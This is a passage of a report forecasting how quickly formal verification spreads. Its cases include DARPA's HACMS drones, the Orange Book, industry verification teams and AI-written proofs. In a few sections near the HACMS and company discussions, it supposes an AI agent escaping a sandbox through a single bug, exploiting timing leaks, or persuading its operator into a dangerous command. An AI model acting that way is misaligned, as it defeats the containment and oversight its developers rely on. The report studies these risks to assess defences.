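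The spread itself might then be quick, because a proof about the most capable AI systems may need to reach only a handful of companies. Redwine and Riddle measured how long technologies took to reach 40% and then 70% of a whole profession.

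## Mission programmes with a deadline: DARPA's HACMS

DARPA's HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) is the clearest example of a mission programme. It ran from August 2012 to early 2017 and aimed to build vehicles that hackers could not take over remotely. Its researchers had a convincing demonstration after 16 months, but in 2026 the US military was still drafting a strategy for using such software widely. A forecaster who takes HACMS as the precedent therefore has to say whether they mean the time to a demonstration or the time to wide use.

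### How the programme worked

DARPA divided HACMS into three phases of 18 months. At the end of each phase, the researchers had to hand over working vehicles to a red team, professional testers hired to attack them. Fisher and colleagues, who managed the programme, explain that the red team also checked whether the vehicles still did their job. Without this check, the researchers could easily have beaten the red team with a drone that ignored all radio messages.

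The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles, with one open and one restricted vehicle in each pair. The "air team" had a hobbyist quadcopter with open-source software and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry pilots. Everyone in the programme could work on the quadcopter, but only people with ties to Boeing had access to the helicopter. The researchers tried out their tools on the quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter. The tools therefore had users outside the research group within a few years, whereas it was a decade or more before CompCert, which had no such arrangement, had any.

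Before anyone changed the software, the red team spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles to establish a baseline. It found serious weaknesses in all of them. While the quadcopter was flying, the team told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke into the helicopter in less than an hour because of configuration and memory errors in third-party components. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune. The baseline made the later tests much more informative, because it showed that these attackers could break into an ordinary vehicle.

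Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the attackers had the source code and all the documents, and even sat in on design meetings. But they could not touch the vehicles. DARPA limited the programme to remote attacks because one attacker can launch them against many vehicles at once, and it assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even a command to crash, and that nobody could stop an enemy from jamming a radio link.

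Those assumptions let the researchers state their requirements briefly. One was that the aircraft carries out only well-formed commands from its ground station. An engineer can translate that into mathematics without deciding what a good mission is.

### Results by phase

In Phase 1, the air team rebuilt the quadcopter. Its original software was a single block, so an attacker who broke into any part of it controlled everything. Within six months, the team changed the processor and restructured the software. It then replaced the software piece by piece, writing much of the new code in Ivory, a language the software company Galois created for the project. Ivory does not allow the operations behind most memory errors. For example, arrays have a fixed length, and programs cannot do arithmetic on memory addresses. A program that compiles is therefore memory-safe, without the programmer having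 to write a separate proof.

That explains how the team could deliver about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code by month 16, when the proof of seL4's 8,700 lines had taken 11 or 12 person-years. Memory safety is a far weaker property than seL4's functional correctness, because a memory-safe autopilot can still steer the aircraft wrongly.

The team used a tool called AGREE to check properties of the whole system. Each component has a contract that states its assumptions about its inputs and its guarantees about its outputs. AGREE then tries to prove that the whole system satisfies its own contract if all the components satisfy theirs. Engineers can repeat this at each level of the design, so they don't have to reason about all the code at once. At the lowest level, they still have to show that the code satisfies its contract, and Cofer and colleagues allowed testing as well as proof for that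 step.

The team proved three things about the quadcopter:

- its software is memory-safe
- it discards any message that is malformed or lacks authentication
- every genuine, well-formed message that reaches it eventually gets to the motor controller

The new version lacked about a fifth of the original's satellite-navigation features. The red team attacked it for six weeks and failed to get in.

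Phase 2 was more realistic, because engineers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle. The team added an unverified camera program running on Linux and put it on the same computer as the code that handled messages from the ground. The seL4 microkernel kept the two in separate partitions. This time the red team also got root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, and in one test it wrecked the camera program while the quadcopter was flying. It could not get out of the partition or disturb the flight.

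The Little Bird flew with a similar design 18 months earlier than planned, and its safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the developers of seL4, describes how Boeing's engineers converted it. They first moved the existing mission software (87,000 lines of C++, according to Cofer and colleagues) into a virtual machine on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got in would still have had access to everything. The engineers then split the software into several virtual machines that could exchange only the messages they needed. They rewrote the most sensitive parts, such as the cryptography and the link to the ground station, as small components that ran without Linux. The camera software stayed in its virtual machine.

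They could then ask what an attacker would gain by capturing each component. An attacker who captured the networking component could alter or inject packets, but could not forge a valid command because the traffic was encrypted. Someone who captured the camera could send false data to the mission manager, which checked that data before using it.

Phase 3 added software that overrides everything else if the aircraft is about to leave a permitted area. In February 2017, a Little Bird took off in Arizona with a safety pilot on board, while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. The attack damaged some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

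In its final report, the red team called the vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack" to a degree rare even in hardened systems already in service. It found no memory corruption, arithmetic faults or breaches of isolation in the verified components it assessed. Some later accounts are less careful. DARPA now says its tools can prove the absence of exploitable vulnerabilities across nearly all military systems, a claim that goes well beyond what tests on two aircraft can show.

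### What the proofs left out

No proof covered the security of a whole aircraft. The seL4 proofs guaranteed isolation between partitions, and further proofs covered much of the code that set the partitions up. The step from isolation to the claim that nobody can hijack the aircraft was an informal argument. The isolation proofs also do not rule out timing leaks, where one program infers another's secrets from how long operations take.

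The helicopter also kept some unverified software in important places. Its flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof like seL4's, because the hardware required it. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the verified mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. Most of the tool that assembled the final software was also unverified.

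These gaps are a good reason to have a red team as well as proofs. A proof covers every possible input but depends on its assumptions, while attackers can look for an assumption that is false. But six weeks is a short time, and a government willing to spend longer might have found something the red team missed.

The method works when the design can enforce the desired property by controlling which components communicate, and more time would not remove this limit. The seL4 developers expect diminishing returns if the property depends on the behaviour of too many trusted components, or of very large ones. This is a serious concern for extending the method to AI, because a large neural network is a very large and opaque component.

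### Where the speed came from

DARPA was willing to fund HACMS because seL4 and CompCert already existed. seL4's contribution to the programme's speed varied by phase. The quadcopter that survived the first test relied on Ivory and on eChronos, a small operating system from the research organisation that had developed seL4, and did not run seL4 itself. At that stage, seL4 had helped mainly by convincing DARPA that the plan could work.

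The Phase 2 result depended directly on seL4, because the red team had root access to a partition and only seL4's isolation kept the team inside it. The proof of seL4 had taken four or five years. If the researchers had needed to produce it first, the Phase 2 test would have come roughly seven years after the programme started, well past its end.

HACMS also benefited from better automation. Many verification tools turn a question about a program into a huge logical formula and pass it to a solver. Fisher and colleagues cite a comparison that ran solvers from different years on the same 2011 computer. The best solver from 2002 took about 1,000 seconds to solve 80 test problems, and the best from 2011 took 40 seconds, a 25-fold improvement from better algorithms alone.

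The deadline probably helped too, by forcing the researchers to be selective. They used a restricted language to get a modest property with little effort across most of the code, saved the strongest proofs for the few components that everything else relied on, and left the camera software unverified in its partition. Fisher and colleagues similarly recommend writing new code together with its proof instead of verifying old code, and not trying to verify everything. Researchers without a delivery date could easily have spent the whole 16 months on a complete proof of the autopilot.

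### From demonstration to adoption

The managers of HACMS hoped that military contracts would begin to require proofs, that contractors would learn to produce them, and that these companies would then apply their skills to civilian products such as pacemakers. During Phase 3, researchers studied how their tools could help with ground robots, ship control systems, networked weapons and satellites. Some studies included a working prototype, but others ended with a report.

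In August 2021, DARPA let anyone at DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, try to break into the quadcopter. Nobody succeeded, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*. This adds only a little to the earlier evidence, because hackers at a convention have much less time than the red team had, and safety rules required DARPA to disable the quadcopter's ability to fly.

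DARPA also funded follow-on programmes to deal with problems that HACMS had mostly avoided, such as old code, programs whose source code is lost, and slow software certification. It applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In 2024 the Army used formal methods to secure a light off-road vehicle, the MRZR, in a test under one of the newer programmes.

Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) call the results of the past decade "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services" in their Army article *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. All three work with DARPA and want the Army to use formal methods more, so they had reason to make the record sound better.

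DARPA began a larger effort in 2025. Its *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* pays for projects of about 24 months on military systems already in service, and an associated Accelerator supports smaller projects of 18 months, with a red-team assessment before and after. The aims include measuring how much money, time and expertise the tools require. DARPA still needs to measure this eight years after HACMS ended, which suggests that earlier projects had not given military buyers convincing figures.

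The first Capstone system is the MQ-9 Reaper, a large drone made by General Atomics. Software upgrades for older weapons like it can involve 12 to 18 months of testing, according to DARPA's *Accelerating cyber resilience* (2025), and the Air Force hopes to find more problems before that stage. The Air Force chose the Reaper because the technical and cultural barriers were lower than elsewhere. Starting there is sensible, but a quick success would be weak evidence of how long a typical weapon would take.

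Technical obstacles also remain. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, September 2025) describes an attempt to run commercial drone software on seL4, the central component of HACMS. The software needs several processor cores, but seL4's support for them was still under development thirteen years after HACMS began, even though it had been on the seL4 team's agenda since 2010. The engineers ran one part of the software on seL4 and the rest in an ordinary simulation, and the drones completed their surveillance mission only in the simulator.

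The most recent overview comes from the Pentagon office responsible for advanced software. Shull (2026), in *Provable Security*, counts over 20 successful transitions of DARPA's technology to military acquisition programmes. However, a Senate committee had still ordered a strategy for moving the research into production, and in May 2026 that strategy was only a draft. Shull blames a shortage of experts, the difficulty of fitting the tools into normal development, the lack of any policy that rewards their use, and a belief that they cost too much, which Shull considers mistaken. In the presentation, Shull also asks how the government should write requirements for such an upgrade and how it would know whether the work had succeeded, which buyers normally settle before they place an order.

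Shull's office proposes that programmes move up through five levels. The lowest requires only an automatically extracted description of the software's structure, the third requires a certificate of memory safety, and the highest requires proofs of security against defined threats. If the military adopts formal methods widely, most of its programmes will probably start near the bottom, well short of what HACMS achieved on the Little Bird.

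The table measures the lags from the start of HACMS in August 2012.

| Payoff | Event | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on a small drone | Quadcopter goes to the red team, about December 2013 | 16 months |
| Demonstration on a military aircraft | Little Bird flies with seL4, July 2015 | 3 years |
| Demonstration under attack in flight | Little Bird survives the cyber-attack, February 2017 | 4.5 years |
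| First deployment | Possibly one of the 20 or more transitions, for which Shull gives no dates | Unclear |
| Wide adoption | Not by May 2026 | More than 13 years |

The deployment row is also unclear because the military says a technology has "transitioned" when another part of the armed forces takes it over, sometimes for further development. Some of Shull's 20 cases may be in daily use, while others may not yet protect anything.

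### An earlier push that failed

HACMS is one programme, and people remember it because it worked. The obvious failure to compare it with is the US government's attempt in the 1980s to create a market for verified secure computers. Lipner (2015), who had reviewed the original rules, recounts the history of this attempt in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

Government evaluators used the Orange Book, a set of criteria that the Defense Department published in 1983, to grade commercial products. Class C2 required familiar features such as access controls and audit records. The B classes added mandatory controls, which stop a program from copying classified data where people without clearance can read it. Class A1, the highest, required a formal argument that the system's specification agreed with a mathematical model of security, but not a proof of the code. An early draft had included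 a higher class with proofs down to the source code, but the final version contained only speculation about it. By one estimate from the time, a trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day.

The officials in charge expected companies to begin at C2 and move up as demand grew, but few did. Lipner's table of evaluations from 1984 to 1998 adds up to 76, including repeat evaluations of the same product. Of these, 32 were at C2 and only 4 at A1.

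Digital Equipment, then one of the world's largest computer makers, was among the companies that aimed for A1. It designed its VAX security kernel to run several operating systems on one machine and keep them apart, much as seL4 later did on the Little Bird. Digital cancelled the evaluation in 1990 because it thought the market was too small, which left no major vendor with a high-security evaluation under way. IBM built a secure version of the Xenix operating system for a lower class, B2, and then gave it to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

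Weak demand was the main cause, but the test also caused trouble. Companies thought they knew what the criteria required, then found that evaluators interpreted them differently or asked for more. One evaluator wrote in 1988 that "security relevant" meant anything the evaluation community felt might be relevant. Companies cannot plan products around requirements that vague, whereas the HACMS researchers knew from the first day what the red team would try to do.

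The specification also fit people's needs poorly. When the Naval Research Laboratory tried a message system based on the standard model of mandatory security, it found the system almost unusable. Designers had to let some programs break the model's rules, and those exceptions weakened the guarantee. A perfect proof would not have helped, because customers did not want the property it established. Lipner concludes that the Orange Book is hard to call anything but a failure as an attempt to create a rich supply of highly secure systems.

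The A1 push belongs only partly to this class. It had government backing and outside tests, but no end date and no particular system to protect, and companies had to pay for development in the hope of later sales. Its lack of a mission programme's features may well explain the missing demonstrations, since DARPA paid for its own and got them on time. It is a less convincing explanation for why adoption failed, because Lipner found that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products, and the managers of HACMS were also counting on government contracts to do that.

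### Are the parts ready for AI?

For the infrastructure around an AI model, the answer is largely yes. A developer who wants to confine an AI agent can start with seL4, and the Phase 2 test closely resembles that use. The partition would hold the agent instead of the camera software, and the red team would again start with root access inside it. The requirement is short, the target is easy to name, and skilled attackers can tell within weeks if the design has an obvious hole.

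Three differences would make the work harder than it was on the Little Bird:

- Large AI models run across many processors and specialised chips, while seL4's proofs still cover one core at a time.
- HACMS took the hardware on trust and left timing leaks aside, which is riskier when the attacker is a capable program that can run on the machine for months.
- An AI agent is useful only if its output leaves the partition. The Little Bird's mission manager could check whether camera data made sense, but there is no comparable check on whether a piece of advice is harmful.

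HACMS also treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate. An AI system that persuaded its operator to give a dangerous command would not have violated any property that the researchers proved.

The behaviour of a general AI system is a much worse fit. A programme manager would have no equivalent of seL4 to build on, because nobody has a verified world model of the open-ended settings where such a system would act. The manager would also lack a short requirement. Six weeks of failed attacks would be weaker evidence, since the attackers and developers might disagree about what counts as harm, much as companies and evaluators disagreed about the Orange Book. DARPA's own spending reflects this divide. Mills and colleagues list its tools for conventional software as ready for the Army to use, but describe its work on AI as exploration. One new programme, for instance, aims to find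 ways to ensure that robots controlled by large AI models follow soldiers' directions.

The short lags from HACMS therefore apply only to AI infrastructure, and only once somebody has funded a programme with a target and a deadline. If such a programme began in January 2027 and kept to the HACMS schedule, it would have a first demonstration in about May 2028 and finish in mid-2031. Adoption could then be faster than it has been in the US military, because the military has to write requirements into contracts with many suppliers, while an AI company that wanted the result could tell its own engineers to use it.

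## Verification teams inside companies

Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Intel have all employed people to check their own products with formal methods. Facebook's team had its tool in routine use within two years and Amazon's within about four, faster than anything in the other two classes. The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than they should, because most of these teams were trying to find bugs, which is easier than proving that there are none.

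### Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, began using formal methods in 2011. An AWS engineer had designed several systems in which many computers cooperate to store data, and was unhappy that bugs persisted in them. The engineer settled on TLA+, a specification language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) explains the method. An engineer writes down the design and the properties it should have, such as never losing data it has accepted. A program called a model checker then searches every sequence of events the design allows, including crashes and lost messages, for one that breaks a property. It can do this only for an instance of limited size, so finding no violation gives high confidence in the design but does not prove it correct for systems of every size.

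The first big success was with DynamoDB, a database that Amazon launched in January 2012. Its designer had already tested the code with simulated network faults and written informal proofs. The designer then learned TLA+ and specified the critical parts in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a way for the system to lose customers' data. Design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to trigger. Another team used TLA+ to check a fix it had designed for a known bug, and the model checker found that the bug could still occur.

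By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and managers were setting aside engineering time for it. AWS (2023) reported that a search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models.

The 2015 article also claims that engineers at every level could get useful results within two to three weeks. But *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that once AWS went beyond the initial teams, many engineers struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than like programming. Some of the early users had taught themselves in their evenings, so they were probably unrepresentative of other engineers. Since 2019 AWS has developed an alternative called P, which lets engineers describe a system as a set of machines that exchange messages.

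Neither language guarantees that the finished code follows the design. Engineers usually ask about this first, and AWS acknowledges in the 2015 article that it does not know whether its code does. In 2023 the company built a tool that compares logs from running systems with their P specifications, but the tool can check only what the systems have done.

For a few components, AWS does prove things about code. Brooker and Desai describe three:

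- Cedar, a language for access policies, which state who may do what. The team proved security properties of a version written in Dafny, then tested the production version against it.
- Firecracker, which runs customers' virtual machines. The team proved key properties of the boundary between a customer's untrusted software and the host computer.
- A faster implementation of RSA encryption for one of Amazon's processors. The team proved it correct with a proof assistant, and throughput rose by up to 94%.

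AWS introduced Cedar in 2023, twelve years after it started using TLA+. Brooker and Desai say that proofs like Cedar's need significant investment, and recommend them for critical security boundaries.

### Facebook

Facebook acquired its tool, Infer, by buying the start-up Monoidics in July 2013. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues describe what happened after the developers arrived that September in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*. Facebook's crash records showed that many Android crashes came from running out of memory or from null pointers, where a program tries to use an object that isn't there. The team therefore began with null-pointer errors and resource leaks, such as files a program opens and never closes. As with the run-time errors that Astrée rules out, nobody had to write a specification.

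At first, Infer ran overnight on the whole Android app. The team picked out 20 to 30 of the problems it reported and assigned them to developers, who fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each code change during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the problems. According to *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, the analysis and its rate of false alarms were the same both times. Developers explained that returning to old code took effort, and that a nightly report might concern code they no longer worked on. When Facebook released Infer as open source in 2015, it put the recent fix rate at around 80%. By 2019, developers had resolved more than 100,000 of Infer's reports.

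To take part in a code review, Infer had to finish in about ten minutes, while a full analysis could take over four hours. It meets this limit with a technique called bi-abduction, which solves

H ∗ A ⊢ H′ ∗ F

Here H describes the program's memory at some point, H′ describes the memory the next procedure requires, and ∗ joins descriptions of separate pieces of memory. Infer works out A, what the program still lacks, and F, what the procedure leaves unchanged. Suppose a program has a valid object x and calls a procedure that requires a valid object y. Then A is "y is valid" and F is "x is valid". Infer adds A to the requirements of the calling code. It stores a short summary of this kind for every procedure, so after a change it reanalyses only the procedures that changed and those that depend on them.

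Infer's good results in code review depended on theory that Facebook had not funded. Imperial College London's *Infer*, an account of the research behind the tool, starts with separation logic, a way of reasoning about memory that researchers proposed in 2001. The first semi-automated tool followed in 2005. Bi-abduction appeared in 2009, the year Monoidics was founded.

### Microsoft

Microsoft's project, SLAM, began in early 2000 and dealt with device drivers, the programs that connect Windows to printers, keyboards and other hardware. Most drivers run inside the Windows kernel, so a faulty one can crash the whole computer, and users blame Windows. *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (Ball, Cook and colleagues, 2004) describes the project from the team's own perspective.

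SLAM checks whether a driver follows rules for using Windows, for example that it must acquire and release a lock in strict alternation. Suppose a driver acquires the lock if x > 0, does some work that leaves x unchanged, and then releases the lock if x > 0. SLAM works in a loop:

1. It replaces the driver with a much simpler program that keeps the order of the steps but tracks only whether the driver holds the lock. Since x has disappeared, each test of x > 0 could go either way.
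2. It searches the simple program for a violation and finds one, in which the driver skips the acquisition and then releases a lock it doesn't hold.
3. It checks whether the real driver could behave like this. It could not, because x > 0 would have to be false and then true.
4. It adds "x > 0" to the facts that the simple program tracks and searches again. This time there is no violation.

The simple program can do everything the real driver can do, and sometimes more. If the simple program never breaks the rule, neither does the driver, as long as SLAM's model of Windows is right. The loop may never end, but *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* reports that SLAM gave a definite answer over 96% of the time on large classes of drivers.

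On 9 March 2001, SLAM found its first bug in a real driver, a known one that a Windows manager had supplied as a test. It found previously unknown bugs that summer. Turning the research prototype into a product, Static Driver Verifier, took longer than the research. Microsoft released a version internally in September 2002, when the tool had run on only about twenty drivers. Ball and colleagues call the following autumn a "descent into chaos". New colleagues from the Windows division expected a finished tool, but it couldn't handle some kinds of rules, and nobody had defined success. A manager in the division helped them write down which drivers the tool had to handle, how fast, and how many false alarms were acceptable (one in every four reports).

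By early 2004, six people in the Windows division were working on the tool full time. During the development of Windows 7, released in 2009, Microsoft required its own drivers to pass the check. The tool ran after all the other tools and still found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

This routine use did not last. Microsoft retired the tool in its *SDV Deprecation Announcement* and dropped it from the 2024 driver kit in favour of CodeQL, which lets engineers search code for known patterns. CodeQL works on more kinds of driver project, but Microsoft conceded that it could not yet match all the old rules. Driver developers who replied to Microsoft were mostly unmoved, because they thought the company had neglected the verifier for years until it was barely usable. A forecast of routine use should allow for this kind of decay, since a safety check has to keep working after its creators move on.

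### Intel

Intel began its verification work after a public mistake that cost it $475 million. In 1994 a professor, Thomas Nicely, drew attention to wrong answers from its Pentium processor, which used a lookup table for division. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) traces the fault to a mathematical mistake in the definition of the table, which left out 16 entries. Eleven of the gaps did no harm, but the other five made some divisions slightly inaccurate. Intel's testers had noticed the problem in May 1994, but it affected only about one in 9 billion values.

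According to *Formally Verifying Processor Security* (McLellan, 2019), managers at Intel told staff never to let this happen again, and in 1996 the company began to prove properties of the Pentium's floating-point unit, which does arithmetic on fractional numbers. *Practical Formal Verification in Microprocessor Design* (Jones, O'Leary and Seger, 2001) describes a method that combined model checking with a proof assistant and had by then evolved over several years of use. Intel had used it to verify an adder against the standard for floating-point arithmetic.

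Intel was more ambitious than the software companies. Schubert's *High Level Formal Verification of Next-Generation Microprocessors* says the main aim for several Pentium 4 designs was to prove them correct rather than to find bugs. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel verified the whole execution cluster, the part of the chip that carries out calculations. Kaivola's *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* says the company stopped using coverage-driven testing on that part entirely. The work took about 20 person-years, close to the total for seL4. Intel could attempt this because arithmetic already has an agreed specification.

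But that specification left out what an attacker can learn by watching how a chip calculates, which a proof that the chip calculates correctly does not cover. Around 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets from a processor by exploiting the way it guesses what a program will do next and runs ahead. McLellan notes that every modern processor had had this weakness for 20 years.

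The methods also spread unevenly within Intel. In 2022, 26 years after the first proofs, KiranKumar, Seligman and colleagues were still asking why adoption was low. Their paper, *Making Formal Property Verification Mainstream*, describes a drive to increase adoption in the company's graphics group.

### How short the lags really are

The table gives two ways to measure each lag, from the start of the company's own effort and from the research it relied on.

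| Company | Earlier research | Company starts | First useful result | Routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | TLA+ (textbook in 2002) | 2011 | About 2012, after 1 year | By 2015, within 4 years |
| Facebook | Separation logic (2001) | 2013 | 2014, after 1 year | By 2015, within 2 years |
| Microsoft | Predicate abstraction (1997) | 2000 | 2001, after 1 to 2 years | By 2009, within 9 years |
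| Intel | Model checking (1981) | 1996 | By 2001, within 5 years | Early 2000s, after 5 to 8 years |

The lag from research to routine use was about 12 years at Microsoft, 13 at Amazon, 14 at Facebook and 20 or more at Intel, close to the 11 to 23 years that Redwine and Riddle found for software technology in general. These figures depend on which idea counts as the start. SLAM and the TLA+ tools also use model checking, which dates from 1981, and counting from then would lengthen the lags to 28 years for Microsoft and 34 for Amazon. Even so, in-house work looks more like the last few years of academic diffusion than an alternative to it, and a company can move quickly if the research is ready.

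The useful results are also weaker than the payoffs in the other classes. A demonstration requires a machine-checked proof about a working system. Intel's proof about its adder and Amazon's later proofs about code meet that test, but Infer's bug reports and Amazon's early TLA+ models do not. SLAM falls in between because it can prove that a driver obeys a particular rule but not that the driver works.

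The four cases are also not independent, because three of them involve Byron Cook. He was one of the two specialists the Windows division hired in 2002, later co-wrote two of the papers that led to Infer, and now leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning. This suggests that experienced people were scarce, and that a company without access to them might take longer.

### Why companies can move quickly

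An in-house team works for the people who decide whether to use its tool, while an outside researcher has to persuade them. Facebook's team could put Infer into the code review system and change how it was deployed when the first arrangement failed. Microsoft's team had the source code for Windows and its drivers, and could ask the engineers who knew them best whether a reported bug was real.

Owning the product also lets a company change it to make verification easier. When Microsoft designed a newer interface for drivers, the team wrote the rules at the same time, and the designers tried to change the interface if a rule was awkward to express. The company could also reuse each rule on thousands of drivers, which spread out the effort of writing it. Software engineers and interns with no background in verification eventually wrote or revised about 150 of the 210 rules in the 2009 release,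 although a senior manager had once said that writing them took a PhD.

Companies can also see what failures cost them. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) points out that the benefits of verification are hard to measure because a prevented failure has hardly any visible consequences. Facebook's crash records and Intel's $475 million bill gave managers a number to compare with the cost of verification, but academic groups rarely have such a number.

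The teams achieved this speed by limiting themselves to problems that suited their tools. Device drivers were a good target for SLAM because they are fairly small and most of the rules they must follow concern the order of steps, not complicated data. SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. Infer's guarantees hold only for code without some common features of phone apps, including several threads running at once, so a clean report does not mean the code has no bugs.

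Deadlines also pushed teams away from proof. In 2016 Facebook's team began work on a tool to prove that a program has no data races, errors in which two threads use the same memory at once and at least one of them changes it. Ten months later, engineers who were about to restructure the Android app asked for help. The team, which had planned to launch in another year, gave up on proof and quickly produced a bug finder, which led to more than 2,500 fixes in the year to March 2018. That was almost certainly the right choice for Facebook, but the bug finder could not have supported a safety case that needed the proof.

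Verification still does not cover some of the most damaging failures. A brief slowdown in a cloud system can cause customers' computers to retry their requests, which adds load and slows the system further until it stops doing useful work. No step in this process violates the design. Amazon's engineers said in 2015 that they knew of no feasible way to predict such failures with a model. Brooker and Desai still call them one of the most important causes of outages and say the tools for understanding them are at an early stage.

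### Jane Street's 25-year wait

In June 2026 the trading firm Jane Street announced that it was building a formal methods team, after 25 years of saying it wasn't interested. It had made exceptions, notably in hardware design, and it relied heavily on type systems, which catch certain kinds of error when code is compiled. But after looking at the cost of verifying the seL4 kernel, it had decided that full verification was not worthwhile even for its most critical software. It quotes the highest published figure, 25 person-years, though even half of that would be a lot for such a small kernel.

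The firm changed its mind because of AI coding agents. They make proofs easier to write, although people still have to guide the difficult ones. They also produce so much code of uneven quality that checking it has become a bottleneck. Finally, agents do better work when they get reliable feedback, which proofs can supply.

The advantages of working in-house are unusually strong at Jane Street. It controls its own version of the OCaml programming language, and its programmers complain when new features for preventing errors arrive late. But it was only starting to interview people when it made the announcement. If it matches Facebook's pace, it will have a tool in routine use in about 2028.

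Jane Street's long refusal to start a verification team matters as much to a forecast as its later reversal. Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft and Intel are in this class because they started, so their lags leave out the time before a company decides to start, which is another form of survivorship bias. Jane Street waited a quarter of a century, even though it had skilled programmers, plenty of money and software in which mistakes are expensive.

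### Would AI developers fit this class?

Like these companies, AI developers own their infrastructure software, which trains their models, runs them for customers and protects them from theft. So they can decide which property to check and refuse any code change that fails. Amazon, Microsoft and Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develop AI models, so the industry already has some of the relevant experience.

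Firecracker is probably the most useful precedent. Its developers treated the software inside the virtual machine as untrusted and proved that key properties of the boundary hold whatever that software does. A developer who wants to confine an AI agent has much the same problem. Infer is a less reassuring model because removing 100,000 bugs makes an app better, but an agent trying to escape may need only one remaining bug.

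Judging by the four cases, an AI developer that set up a verification team in January 2027 could expect a first useful result between 2028 and 2032 and routine use between 2029 and 2036. The early dates are more likely for finding bugs in designs and code. Intel's pace is a better guide than Facebook's for proofs about a security boundary, although AI-written proofs may shorten the work.

The decision to start is harder to predict. Public signs that a company has started would include job advertisements for proof engineers, a named component with a stated property, and a check that can block a release. A lab that builds a model good at proving theorems has not necessarily started, since it may never apply the model to its own software.

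The lack of a specification is still the obstacle to verifying the behaviour of a general AI model, and these companies' work doesn't show how to overcome it. Facebook chose to check for errors that every program should avoid, and Intel could use the rules of arithmetic as its specification.

Amazon's automated reasoning checks are the closest thing to an in-house product for AI behaviour. The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update*, the introduction to a December 2025 podcast with Cook and Fisher, describes how they work. A customer supplies a written policy, such as a staff handbook or a city's zoning laws. The service translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which the customer tests on examples and corrects. The service then translates an AI agent's output into the same variables and checks it against the rules.

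The logical step is exact, but both translations can go wrong. If a handbook grants extra leave after "long service", someone has to decide how many years that means, and the checker will apply that number even if it is a bad choice. Such checking is still an advance for companies that want an agent to follow rules they have already written. It does not help with harms that nobody has described, or with outputs that do not fit the variables.

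AI companies also have weaker incentives to invest in verification than Intel and Facebook had. Intel paid for its own error, whereas much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. Facebook could count its crashes every day, but an AI company may have no smaller failures before a catastrophe to persuade managers to act. Intel began its proofs two years after the failure that prompted them, which would be too late for a tool meant to prevent the first catastrophe.

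## How much of the delay AI-written proofs remove

seL4, CompCert and the HACMS vehicles all date from years when people wrote proofs by hand. By late 2026, AI agents were writing most of the proofs in the leading verification projects, far more cheaply. The old lags therefore need a correction, but a smaller one than the agents' speed suggests, because proofs were only part of the wait. CompCert took 3 years to reach a public release and another 7 to 10 to reach a first deployment. Faster proofs would have helped mainly with the first 3.

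### The parts of a lag

The wait for a verified product includes six kinds of work: developing methods, writing proofs, writing and checking specifications, integrating the verified component, getting it certified and bought, and training people. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues discussed five obstacles to this work:

- Experts were scarce. A 2006 study had put their number at under 5,000 worldwide.
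- Proofs took a lot of effort, often several person-years.
- Verified programs tended to run slower. Each shortcut that speeds up a program needs more proof, so researchers stopped adding shortcuts once the speed was acceptable.
- Verification delayed a product's release.
- A proof could rest on assumptions that the real system did not meet.

They also named unsolved problems, such as modelling real processors, handling programs that do several things at once, and winning over developers. An Amazon engineer won over colleagues by presenting model checking as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

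The table matches these obstacles to the parts of a lag, with a rough judgement of how much AI had helped by late 2026.

| Part of the lag | Obstacle in 2017 | Help from AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developing methods | Few good models of real systems | Some, with experts in charge |
| Writing proofs | Years of effort | Very large |
| Writing and checking specifications | Wrong assumptions, weak guarantees | AI drafts, people still check |
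| Integration | Slow code, unfamiliar tools | Moderate |
| Certification and purchasing | Delay, and little legal pressure to verify | Little |
| Training people | Too few experts | Fewer proof writers needed, but still expert reviewers |

### Software that AI verified in 2026

The best-documented case is SymCrypt, the library that supplies encryption to Windows. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean*, Ho, Fournet and colleagues (2026) describe how they verified 16,700 lines of its code, some already deployed and some experimental. The code is in Rust, a language with strict rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory. A tool called Aeneas uses those rules to translate the code into mathematical functions in Lean. AI agents then prove that the functions compute what the published encryption standards require and that the code never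 crashes. Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the agents or read their proofs.

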